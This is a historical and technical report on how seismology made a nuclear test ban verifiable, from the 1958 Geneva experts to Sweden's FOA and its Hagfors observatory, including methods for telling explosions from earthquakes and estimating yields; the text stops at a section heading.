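# Neutral States and the Seismic Verification of a Nuclear Test Ban

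## Why a test ban depended on seismology, and where neutral states sat

A nuclear test ban is an agreement among states not to set off nuclear explosions. The broadest, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, forbids them everywhere. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Governments began negotiating a ban of that scope in 1958 and argued from the start about verification, the collection and assessment of evidence on whether the parties comply.

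For underground tests, that evidence comes mainly from seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth. Seismologists from countries outside both Cold War alliances, notably Sweden, did much of the work that made this evidence usable. Their main forum was the Group of Scientific Experts (the Group), a body of government-appointed seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. The Group designed an international monitoring system and tested it in three global trials. The problem it worked on dates from the late 1950s, when the nuclear powers learned to test underground.

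### What a buried explosion leaves behind

The first campaigns against testing were about fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Fallout also delayed the tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes Gerald Johnson, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory's test programme, on waiting up to three weeks for a suitable wind in 1956. Burying the bomb removed the problem. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier under the Nevada Test Site, the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed in the ground. Its yield, or the energy it released, was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

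An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Sound carries so well in the ocean that instruments can pick up even a small explosion 10,000 kilometres away. If the explosion is deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris, and an observer abroad can detect little besides seismic waves. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. A seismic station, which is a site where instruments record the motion of the ground, can detect it thousands of kilometres away. A seismologist can use the arrival times at several stations to work out where the wave started.

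Earthquakes produce P-waves too, so seismologists call any sudden source of such waves a seismic event until they have identified it. They express its size as a magnitude, calculated from the strength of the recorded waves on a logarithmic scale where each additional unit means waves ten times larger. The relation between magnitude and a bomb's yield depends on the rock.

About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves comparable to those from the Rainier test. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station farther than 250 miles away had detected the shot. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that this record contains numerous other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Seismologists could not identify an event from one station's record; they first had to match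 signals from many stations to that event.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to monitor a ban, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. No neutral state took part. The West sent a single team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians, and the East sent four delegations, from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, who took part, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, later released by the CIA, that the three smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written. The organisers kept the meeting outside the UN framework because the blocs could not have had equal numbers inside it, according to Schmalberger's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991),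 a guide from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

The experts agreed fairly easily on how to monitor the air and the sea. Underground tests took longer to settle, and monitoring them determined the size of the whole network. At the time, the experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake by its seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it up at some stations and down at others. To apply this method with confidence, the Western scientists wanted a clear first movement at no fewer than five stations, and small explosions give clear signals only at stations that are close or have very little background vibration.

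From that requirement two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that a network able to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would need about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110 control posts, with existing earthquake observatories to fill the gaps. The Western side objected that anyone could swap a few wires in a seismograph and turn an upward first movement into a downward one. A network that relied on stations run by the suspect would be worth little. (The same objection would later hang over every scheme for pooling national data.)

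Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed the compromise of raising the target from one kiloton to five and making do with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have a small array of around ten seismometers and about 30 specialists. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory. The conference adopted the plan, which became known as the Geneva system.

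The experts claimed that the system would identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. It would also detect underground explosions of one kiloton, but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Schmalberger later wrote that the network could not detect explosions below five kilotons, but this confuses detecting an event with identifying what caused it, a distinction that Scoville makes. The unidentified events above five kilotons were the politically awkward ones, because someone might have to inspect the sites. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

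Both figures rested on the records of one nuclear explosion, Rainier, and held for less than six months. In January 1959 the American negotiators reported that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, and that the system's real threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation argued that firing a bomb inside a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, though an American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

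Romney's numbers were badly wrong. Richards and Zavales put the true figure for the Soviet Union and China, as seismologists understood it by the early 1970s, at approximately zero. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 and above, but later counts give about 7,500. He had also underestimated what a dense network could detect and how strongly explosions of a given yield shake the ground. But politicians had his figures in front of them while they were deciding.

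### Inspection, and the treaty of 1963

In an on-site inspection, a team would have gone to the area of an unexplained event. According to Scoville, it would have looked for recently used shafts or tunnels, signs of excavation, and traces of the supplies and instruments that a test needs. If suspicion was strong and the location precise, the inspectors might have drilled hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviet government wanted each inspection to be a political decision, subject to a veto, and saw any larger number of visits as a licence for espionage.

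Seismology could not yet support precise criteria either. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton device, in a salt formation in New Mexico, and seismologists located it from its waves as if it were an unknown event. They estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, but it was actually about 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet side had proposed, an event at the estimated depth would have counted as an earthquake. The true site also lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched.

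The bargaining came to center on the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States offered to limit the ban on underground tests at first to explosions above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Later measurements put that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site. The United States also asked for roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government offered three. Both sides had stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. The talks among the three nuclear powers broke up in January 1962.

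Soviet policy then changed direction. In March 1962 Khrushchev argued that each country's own instruments were enough, even for underground tests. He pointed out that the Americans had promptly announced a Soviet underground test that February, and added that neutral states owned such instruments too. Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), singles out the mention of neutral instruments as a departure from earlier Soviet statements. Swedish evidence supported Khrushchev's point, since a station there had registered the first Soviet underground explosion in October 1961.

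After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union moved closer to agreement. The Soviet government offered to accept three sealed automatic stations on its territory, the so-called black boxes, and two or three inspections a year. By March 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven stations and seven inspections a year. The two governments were still four or five inspections a year apart, and neither closed the gap. President Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban, whatever the number of inspections.

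Khrushchev announced on 2 July 1963 that he would accept a test ban that did not cover underground explosions. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet his Soviet colleagues and learned that they were all away or otherwise unavailable. The negotiators agreed on a text ten days after the talks began. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three foreign ministers signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits them underground so long as no radioactive debris crosses the border of the testing state. The treaty contains no verification provisions, and each party was to monitor the others by its own means.

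Testing could therefore continue underground, the one environment in which verification was hard. Over the next three decades the nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had demanded of them in 1963, even without the Geneva system, which nobody ever built. That gave test-ban supporters a reason to return to the subject, and by then there was a forum where states without nuclear weapons could raise it.

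### The Geneva conference and its eight new members

That forum was the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which opened in Geneva in March 1962. Its predecessor, the Ten-Nation Committee, had five members from NATO and five from the Warsaw Pact, and it collapsed in 1960 when the Warsaw Pact members walked out. Khrushchev wanted to add five states from outside the alliances. The Western governments resisted, because three equal groups would have resembled his "troika", a plan to give Western, communist and neutral states equal shares in running international bodies. The two sides settled on eight: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Sweden got its seat because the United States suggested it.

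Diplomats and historians often call all eight "neutral", or all eight "non-aligned", and the two words are not interchangeable:

- A **neutral state** belonged to neither military alliance and professed to stay out of their wars. Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland were neutral in this sense, and of the four only Sweden sat on the committee in 1962.
- A **non-aligned state**, such as India or Mexico, stood outside the two blocs politically but did not necessarily claim neutrality in war.
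- An **allied state** had joined NATO or the Warsaw Pact. That did not always settle how it voted: Canada sided with the eight so often that delegates joked about a ninth non-aligned member.

The committee stayed in Geneva but changed its name as it grew. Sweden was still submitting papers to the Eighteen-Nation Committee in 1969, and by 1971 the body had become the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. It later became the Committee on Disarmament and finally the Conference on Disarmament, which had forty members by 1991. In this report, "the Geneva disarmament conference" refers to the body under all four names.

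A seat did not bring much power at first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union continued to discuss the test ban privately in a subcommittee of three, and they drafted the 1963 treaty in Moscow without the other members. The eight could still criticise both sides and make suggestions, as they did jointly in a memorandum of 1962. France boycotted the committee.

Sweden was better equipped for this than the other seven. Jacobson and Stein note that it alone kept technical advisers on its delegation throughout, one a specialist in the mechanical effects of nuclear explosions and the other in nuclear chemistry. Both came from the defence research establishment in Stockholm, and the delegation also drew on the seismological station at Uppsala University. This expertise could also have military use, since Sweden was then debating whether to build its own bomb. In June 1963 Swedish police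 arrested Colonel Stig Wennerström, one of the country's disarmament specialists, and a court later convicted him of spying for the Soviet Union.

On 1 August 1962 Alva Myrdal proposed on Sweden's behalf that verification of a test ban build on existing seismological stations instead of a new international network. She argued that this would cost far less, and that scientists would have little enthusiasm for posts whose only task was to police a treaty. From public sources, her delegation had counted about 800 stations already at work around the world, roughly half of which had taken an active part in the International Geophysical Year, the scientific programme of 1957. Within six weeks of a French underground test that May, seismologists in 65 countries had reported it to an American government agency. Jacobson and Stein call the inventory of stations superficial but impressive. It could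 not show whether the stations' instruments were good enough to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

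## How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

Myrdal's delegation had counted stations, but a station helps to police a test ban only if seismologists can use its records to detect an event against the constant vibration of the ground, measure its size, decide whether it was an explosion or an earthquake (discrimination), and estimate the yield if it was an explosion. With distant stations, discrimination requires a stronger signal than detection. That is why the experts of 1958 could promise to detect one-kiloton tests but not to identify most of them.

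### Finding a weak signal

Wind, sea waves and industry constantly shake the ground. Above this noise, a good station records tens or hundreds of real signals a day, many of them from small sources nearby. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American technical review, counts about 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 worldwide each day. The number rises about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that, so monitoring down to magnitude 3 means sorting about 210 events a day.

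P-waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source. Until the 1990s most test monitoring relied on these distant, or teleseismic, waves, because stations could record them from outside the testing country. Regional waves, which seismologists record within about 1,600 kilometres of the source, carry more information, but the Earth's complicated outer layers distort them.

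A seismic array, which is a group of seismometers spread over an area, makes weak signals easier to detect. A P-wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the records by the delays that a wave from a chosen direction would produce, then adds them together. With N seismometers, the signal in the sum is N times as large as in a single record, because the peaks line up. The noise differs between seismometers and partly cancels out, so it grows only by a factor of about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore also improves by a factor of about √N. The set of delays that gives the largest sum shows which direction the wave came from.

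NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993) describes two Norwegian arrays. NORESS, which dates from 1985, had 25 seismometers on rings about three kilometres across, so its ideal gain is √25, or 5. A P-wave half as strong as the noise at each seismometer would be invisible there, but in the summed signal it would be two and a half times as strong as the noise. On the logarithmic magnitude scale, a factor of five equals 0.7 units. The older NORSAR array, completed in 1970, had 22 groups of nine seismometers, or 198 in all, so its ideal gain is about 14, or 1.15 units.

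Real arrays fall short of these figures. A wave changes shape as it crosses the 100 kilometres of NORSAR, so the peaks no longer line up exactly. Seismometers that are too close together also record much the same noise.

### Two measures of size

Seismologists measure an event's size on two kinds of wave. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave, which at a distant station moves the ground up and down about once a second:

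mb = log₁₀(A/T) + q(Δ, h)

A is the largest movement of the ground in the P-wave, in micrometres, and T is the period, the number of seconds one oscillation takes. The last term, q, corrects for the distance Δ and depth h of the source. Beno Gutenberg introduced this correction in the 1940s, and seismologists still use it (Saloor and Okal, 2020, *The body-wave magnitude mb*).

The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, usually with periods of about 20 seconds. Seismologists have proposed many versions of it. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, reduce them to one general form: the logarithm of the amplitude, plus corrections for path, distance and the filtering of the record. A widely used version is:

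Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀ Δ + 3.3

Here Δ is in degrees of arc, each about 111 kilometres. A surface wave with a period of 20 seconds that moves the ground by one micrometre at a distance of 50 degrees gives an Ms of −1.3 + 2.8 + 3.3, or 4.8.

For both magnitudes, seismologists average the values from many stations, but the results still depend on which agency does the measuring. For explosions, the US Geological Survey and the test-ban treaty's data centre in Vienna get similar values of mb, but for earthquakes the Survey's values are about 0.45 higher. Anyone comparing mb with Ms should therefore not mix figures from different agencies.

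### Why an explosion makes weak surface waves

A buried explosion lasts a fraction of a second and pushes the rock outward in every direction. This efficiently produces P-waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This shears the rock and produces strong surface waves and strong S-waves, which shake the ground at right angles to their direction of travel.

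An earthquake also usually involves a larger area of rock and takes longer than an explosion that produces the same P-wave, so more of its energy goes into slow oscillations. Woods, Kedar and Helmberger (1993) describe explosions as significantly richer in short-period energy in *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*. Since mb measures motion at periods of about one second and Ms at about 20 seconds, a shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb.

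Comparing the two magnitudes also avoids the weaknesses of the 1958 first-motion method. It does not require a clear first movement, and swapped wires would not affect it, because they turn the record upside down without changing the size of the waves.

Seismologists disagree somewhat about how well they understand the method. Stevens and Day (1985), in *The physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, compared six simulated earthquakes with eight models of explosions and found several causes acting together. Anderson and colleagues call the physical basis "quite mature". But one of those colleagues, Neil Selby of the British seismology centre at Blacknest, later wrote in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) that seismologists still do not fully understand it. He gives North Korea's nuclear tests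 as the reason.

### A screening test, and the explosions that strained it

The data centre in Vienna screens out events that look clearly natural, removing them from its list, and leaves governments to judge whether any of the rest were nuclear explosions. It treats an event as a possible explosion until the measurements indicate otherwise, because screening out a real explosion would be a far worse mistake than keeping an earthquake on the list.

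Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, prepared an example of such a test for the treaty organisation's experts. Its constants are theirs and not the ones in the centre's routine work:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

The test first assumes that the event was an explosion, for which Ms is on average 1.4 below mb. The top line is how far the surface waves exceed that expectation. The bottom line is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, with n the number of stations that measured Ms. A large Z means that the surface waves are too strong for an explosion. A statistician uses Z to calculate a p-value, the probability that an explosion would produce surface waves at least that strong. If the p-value is close to zero, seismologists can screen out the event.

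A hypothetical shallow earthquake has an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 4.4, measured at 27 stations. The numerator of Z is 1.18 and the standard error is 0.39, so Z is 3.0. Only about one explosion in 770 would have surface waves that strong, so the centre could reasonably screen the event out.

North Korea's 2009 test had the same mb of 4.62, and its average Ms across 27 stations was 3.687. An average explosion of that mb would have had an Ms of 3.22, so the numerator is now 0.467, Z is 1.19, and the p-value is 0.12. About one explosion in eight would look at least this much like an earthquake, so the event correctly stays on the list. But the result is not comfortable, because the test's surface waves were about three times as strong as the average for an explosion of that mb.

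The country's first test, in 2006, had shown the same peculiarity. Pearce's *North Korea* reports that it was one of ten events that day that the centre did not screen out, out of more than 100 in its bulletin. The 2009 test was also kept, but only narrowly. Because both explosions were so close to the screening threshold, seismologists reconsidered where to set it, which led to two changes.

Selby and two colleagues recommended a screening line with a slope of 1, so that only the difference between Ms and mb counts. The slope matters most for small events. If a line with a slope of 1 and another with a slope of 1.25 meet at mb 6, the steeper line is half a unit lower at mb 4. A small explosion with rather strong surface waves can then fall above the steeper line, on the earthquake side.

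The other proposed change concerns the standard error. Averaging over n stations reduces the effect of random noise at each station, which is the 0.1 divided by n in the formula. It does not reduce errors that all the stations share, such as a wrong assumption about the depth of the event or the surrounding rock, and these make up the 0.15. If an analyst treated all of the variation as station noise, the standard error for 27 stations would fall from 0.39 to about 0.1, and Z for the 2009 test would rise to almost 5. Anderson and colleagues report that the usual calculation led to this error and would have screened out a nuclear explosion. With their own formulation, which they calibrated on 59 explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events, the p-value was 0.15.

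Neither change explains why the surface waves were so strong. Selby lists yield, depth and the weakening of P-waves along their path as possible influences. He says a third North Korean test, in 2013, showed the same pattern.

For small events, seismologists now rely more on regional stations, where they compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies, because an explosion has relatively strong P-waves. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, applied this comparison to six North Korean tests and six aftershocks, and found a negligible chance of confusing the two above four cycles per second. They warn that this result may not apply to ordinary earthquakes in the area. After some analysts claimed that North Korea had secretly tested a small device on 12 May 2010, *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* applied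 the same comparison at stations within 400 kilometres of the test site and found that the event looked like an earthquake.

The National Research Council reports that regional methods can identify explosions of only a few tons in some parts of the world. They work less well in places such as the Middle East, where the rock weakens S-waves more than P-waves and so makes an earthquake look more like an explosion. No seismic method establishes that an explosion was nuclear. Confirming this for an underground explosion of less than a few kilotons may take an on-site inspection.

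### From magnitude to yield

Once seismologists have identified an explosion, they can estimate its yield from mb. The National Research Council gives a relation based on past tests:

mb = A + B log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. (This A is a constant and has nothing to do with the amplitude in the earlier formulas.) For most past tests above about one kiloton, B is 0.75. The value of A depends on how well P-waves travel away from the site: 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site, 4.30 for the Arctic island site of Novaya Zemlya, and 4.05 for Nevada. The logarithms of 1, 10 and 150 are 0, 1 and 2.18, which gives these magnitudes:

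| Site | 1 kiloton | 10 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 5.20 | 6.08 |
| Novaya Zemlya | 4.30 | 5.05 | 5.93 |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 4.80 | 5.68 |

The difference of 0.4 between Kazakhstan and Nevada corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in yield. An explosion of mb 5.0 has a yield of about 5 kilotons in Kazakhstan and 18 in Nevada. This mattered politically because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada constant to a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have estimated its yield at about 510 kilotons.

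Local rock and depth add further uncertainty. Explosions of the same yield in hard rock, in salt or below the water table differ in magnitude by only about 0.1 units once seismologists have corrected for the path the waves took, but soft rock can make a large difference. In 1979 the Soviet Union fired a device of about a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine, and its magnitude of 3.3 implied only about a third of the actual yield.

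The value of B is uncertain for small explosions. It is 0.75 because testers usually buried larger bombs deeper. For explosions at a single depth it is 1, and the National Research Council uses that value below mb 4, since testers are unlikely to bury a very small device as shallowly as a B of 0.75 assumes. With the Kazakh constant, the estimated yield of an mb 2.8 event is about 6 tons if B is 0.75 and 22 tons if it is 1.

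### When the surface wave is missing

Comparing mb with Ms requires a surface wave, and small explosions often do not produce one visible above the noise. The analyst then has a clear P-wave but no visible surface wave on the long-period record. Seismologists at FOA, the Swedish defence research establishment, argued that this absence was itself evidence. If an earthquake of that mb would almost certainly have produced a visible surface wave, the lack of one points to an explosion.

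*Seismic event identification by negative evidence* presents a decision model that relates the probabilities of identifying explosions and of raising false alarms to the smallest signals that short-period and long-period instruments can detect.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly a blank record, one with no visible surface wave, points to an explosion. Suppose that noise at a station hides any surface wave below Ms 3.8. Suppose also that Ms averages 0.2 below mb for earthquakes and 1.4 below mb for explosions, and that individual events scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. At mb 4.8, the average Ms is then 4.6 for earthquakes and 3.4 for explosions, so about 5 in 100 earthquakes and 79 in 100 explosions leave a blank record. A blank record is therefore about 14 times as likely after an explosion as after an earthquake.

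At mb 4.0, a blank record is much weaker evidence of an explosion. Nearly all explosions leave one, but so do half of earthquakes. That makes a blank record only about twice as likely from an explosion as from an earthquake. Because earthquakes are much more common than explosions, an event with a blank record is still probably an earthquake.

FOA tried the method on North American events recorded at the Hagfors Observatory in Sweden, and reported that it extended the mb–Ms test down by about half a magnitude. With B at 0.75, that means the test works on explosions between four and five times smaller. This was a substantial gain for a country with one main observatory, since it required no new instruments. But the figure comes from a single data set, and the gain elsewhere would depend on the noise at the station and on the region's earthquakes. The surface waves of a large earthquake on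 the other side of the world can also hide those of a small one, so the analyst has to be sure that the record was otherwise quiet when the smaller waves would have arrived.

Other seismologists have made similar use of the absence of a detectable signal. When they calculate the mb of a weak event, they can include the noise levels at stations that detected nothing, so that the average does not depend only on the stations with the strongest signals. NORSAR developed threshold monitoring, which continuously calculates the largest event that could have happened at a chosen place without the arrays detecting it. For the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, three arrays more than 1,000 kilometres away could keep that limit below mb 3.

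### Depth and muffled explosions

An event that was definitely more than about ten kilometres deep was almost certainly not an explosion, because nobody can place a bomb that far down. Depth is especially useful because deep earthquakes, like explosions, have weak surface waves. The mb–Ms test therefore usually cannot identify them as earthquakes, and negative evidence would wrongly suggest that they were explosions.

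Depth is hard to measure from far away. The P-waves that reach distant stations leave the source heading downward, so they travel a slightly shorter path if the source is deeper. A source that is a little deeper and occurs a little later therefore produces almost the same arrival times. The Gnome explosion of 1961 had shown that depth estimates could be badly wrong. A better indication of depth is the delay between the direct P-wave and one that first travels up and reflects off the surface. For a source ten kilometres deep, the delay is about three seconds, and an analyst may be able to see both arrivals. At half a kilometre it is a fraction of a second, and the two merge. Analysts can therefore show that some earthquakes were deep, but they can rarely show that an event was as shallow as a bomb. For the 2006 North Korean test they fixed the depth at the surface, an assumption that was consistent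 with the data but not proved by them.

Anderson and Selby suggested combining the depth test with the mb–Ms test. Under Fisher's method, a standard procedure for doing this, an event with a p-value of 0.04 on each test has a joint p-value of about 0.012. Two results that are each too weak to screen out an earthquake may therefore be enough together. They demonstrated the combination only with a simulated depth test, so it remained a proposal.

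Decoupling is a harder problem because it is deliberate. In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock and produces strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock springs back without permanent damage. The waves then look like those of a much smaller explosion. Albert Latter raised this idea in 1959.

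Only two nuclear explosions provide good measurements of how much a cavity reduces the seismic signal. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a device of 0.38 kilotons, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.85 magnitude units. Calculations just before the test had predicted a factor of about 125. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The explosion was too large for full decoupling, and the signal was reduced by a factor of only 12 to 15. Its magnitude was 4.06, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

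The National Research Council calculates from these results that a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion at Azgir would have a magnitude of about 2.4, compared with more than 4 for an ordinary one. A magnitude of 2.4 is far too small for the mb–Ms test, so identification would depend on regional stations. These have an advantage because the cavity muffles high frequencies less, and regional stations can record them where the rock transmits them well. For a ten-kiloton explosion, the cavity would reduce the signal by a calculated factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but only about 15 at ten cycles per second.

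Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above ten kilotons, but they disagree about the range from one to ten. Some geologists and weapons specialists argue that a state could use a cavity similar to the very large ones that industry has created in salt. The seismologists who advised the National Research Council consider a secret test of that size not credible, and expect that existing stations would probably detect it. Their main argument is that there are so few measurements. Nobody has shown that decoupling can reduce the signal by a factor of 70 for anything much larger than Sterling, and computer models adjusted to fit Sterling predicted a factor of 50 to 65 at Azgir, about four times what the stations recorded.

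## Sweden's observatory and its published findings

The Swedish seismologists who treated a missing surface wave as evidence worked for FOA, which until 1968 also studied how Sweden could build its own nuclear bomb.

### From bomb research to test monitoring

A couple of weeks after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Sweden's military leaders asked the newly founded FOA how the country might use the new technology. FOA replied in 1948 that the prospects for a weapons programme were good. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), the state company AB Atomenergi was to supply plutonium from its reactors while FOA worked on the weapons, with a goal of 100 tactical warheads. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could make a bomb if it had the plutonium.

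In July 1958 the Swedish parliament restricted FOA to "protection research", meaning studies of how to defend the country against a nuclear attack. Jonter (2001) worked through FOA's declassified archives for *Sweden and the Bomb* and concluded that it overstepped this limit at least a couple of times to estimate what producing a bomb would take and cost. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped him get the papers declassified, disagreed with his analysis of the protection research. The programme ended in 1968, when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The country still had no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and no secure supply of heavy water for its reactors.

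FOA's protection research included the study of other countries' nuclear weapons, which gave it a reason to follow their tests. It had monitored radioactivity in the air since the 1950s. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000) reports that FOA detected leaks from six Soviet and two American underground tests between 1966 and 1990. FOA also supplied the technical advisers on Sweden's delegation in Geneva.

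FOA was also well funded. Bergelin, Lundin and Stenlås (2025), in *Militär forskning och forskningens militarisering*, a history of Swedish military research, report that FOA and AB Atomenergi together received up to two-fifths of the state's research grants in the early Cold War. In the mid-1960s FOA alone received more than twice as much as Uppsala University, then the country's largest. They connect this spending with neutrality, because a country outside the alliances needed a strong defence to be credible, and therefore its own arms industry and research. These budgets were shrinking by the end of the 1960s, but FOA already had its laboratories and staff.

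The bomb designs contributed much less, since they are of little help in reading a seismogram. *Seismic identification using short period Hagfors data* (1972), an early study of the Swedish records by the FOA seismologist Hans Israelson, cites nine works, none of them about weapons. Three are by FOA's own seismologists, four are by seismologists elsewhere, and two are on statistics.

FOA's seismologists also published their results in journals and books, although Bergelin and colleagues describe Swedish military research as a closed world whose files historians could rarely see until recent years. Swedish diplomats used the seismologists' results in Geneva.

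### The ten-country study of 1968

In the year that Sweden renounced nuclear weapons, a group of seismologists completed an assessment of test monitoring for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They came from Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Romania, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of these ten countries had nuclear weapons. Brune (1969), in *Seismic methods for monitoring underground nuclear explosions*, a review of the resulting book, names eleven members, including Ulf Ericsson of FOA, the Soviet seismologist Pasechnik and the American Frank Press, who had asked without success to meet his Soviet colleagues in Moscow five years before the assessment.

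The British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, summarised the seismologists' conclusions for the House of Commons in November 1968 (Hansard, 1968). He said they could now distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to the equivalent of 10 kilotons in hard rock. They expected to improve on this, but had not yet shown that their methods worked at lower yields. An explosion in softer material or in an underground cavity would produce weaker signals, so it might look smaller than it was or go unidentified.

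Brune called the book timely and competent but noticed a source of confusion. The seismologists discussed their evidence in magnitudes but stated their joint conclusions only in kilotons. P-waves travel better from eastern Kazakhstan than from Nevada, so the same threshold in kilotons was easier to meet at the Soviet site.

Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, gives other figures from the study. Explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, those of 1 to 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions, and those below 1 kiloton were difficult to detect. These figures concern detection and Stewart's concern identification, so the two sets are compatible. Console, an Italian seismologist who later served in the Group, adds that the network envisaged in the study had about 50 to 100 high-quality stations, well below the number of control posts in the Geneva system of 1958.

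According to SIPRI's own page on *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), many delegations at the UN General Assembly welcomed a summary of the study. SIPRI circulated a short technical update in February 1970 and wrote a second, the *1971 Progress Report*, for a wider audience. The original study had given governments on both sides a common statement of what seismology could do, written with the help of scientists from their own countries. What it could do below 10 kilotons remained unsettled, and FOA was by then collecting relevant records.

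### The observatory at Hagfors

FOA searched the province of Värmland for a quiet place to record nuclear tests and chose a site about ten kilometres north of the town of Hagfors. The site is far from industry but connected to the power grid, and its bedrock is uniform granite, which distorts incoming waves very little. Alva Myrdal, by then Sweden's disarmament minister, opened the observatory in 1969 with the words "The globe is very small thanks to the seismological instruments." *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, by Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic of FOI (as FOA is now called), gives the observatory's purpose as recording signals from nuclear tests for research and for sharing with other countries. People in the town nevertheless called it the "Secret house".

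Hagfors was also at a useful distance from the main test sites. It is roughly 4,000 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan and 8,300 from Nevada, both within the range where P-waves lose little strength. Novaya Zemlya, at 2,200 kilometres, is just short of that range.

The observatory had three stations in a triangle, at Hagfors, Äppelbo and Stöllet. Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons describe how it made its paper records in *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks*. The signals went to a circular tape memory, and a plotter printed them on rolls about 40 centimetres wide only when a trigger started it. This kind of memory holds the most recent ground motion, so the printout can include the part of a signal that arrived before the trigger reacted. Printing only when triggered saved paper, but a signal too weak to start the plotter was not printed. FOI still has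 the rolls from 1969 to 1983.

### Ninety per cent of explosions

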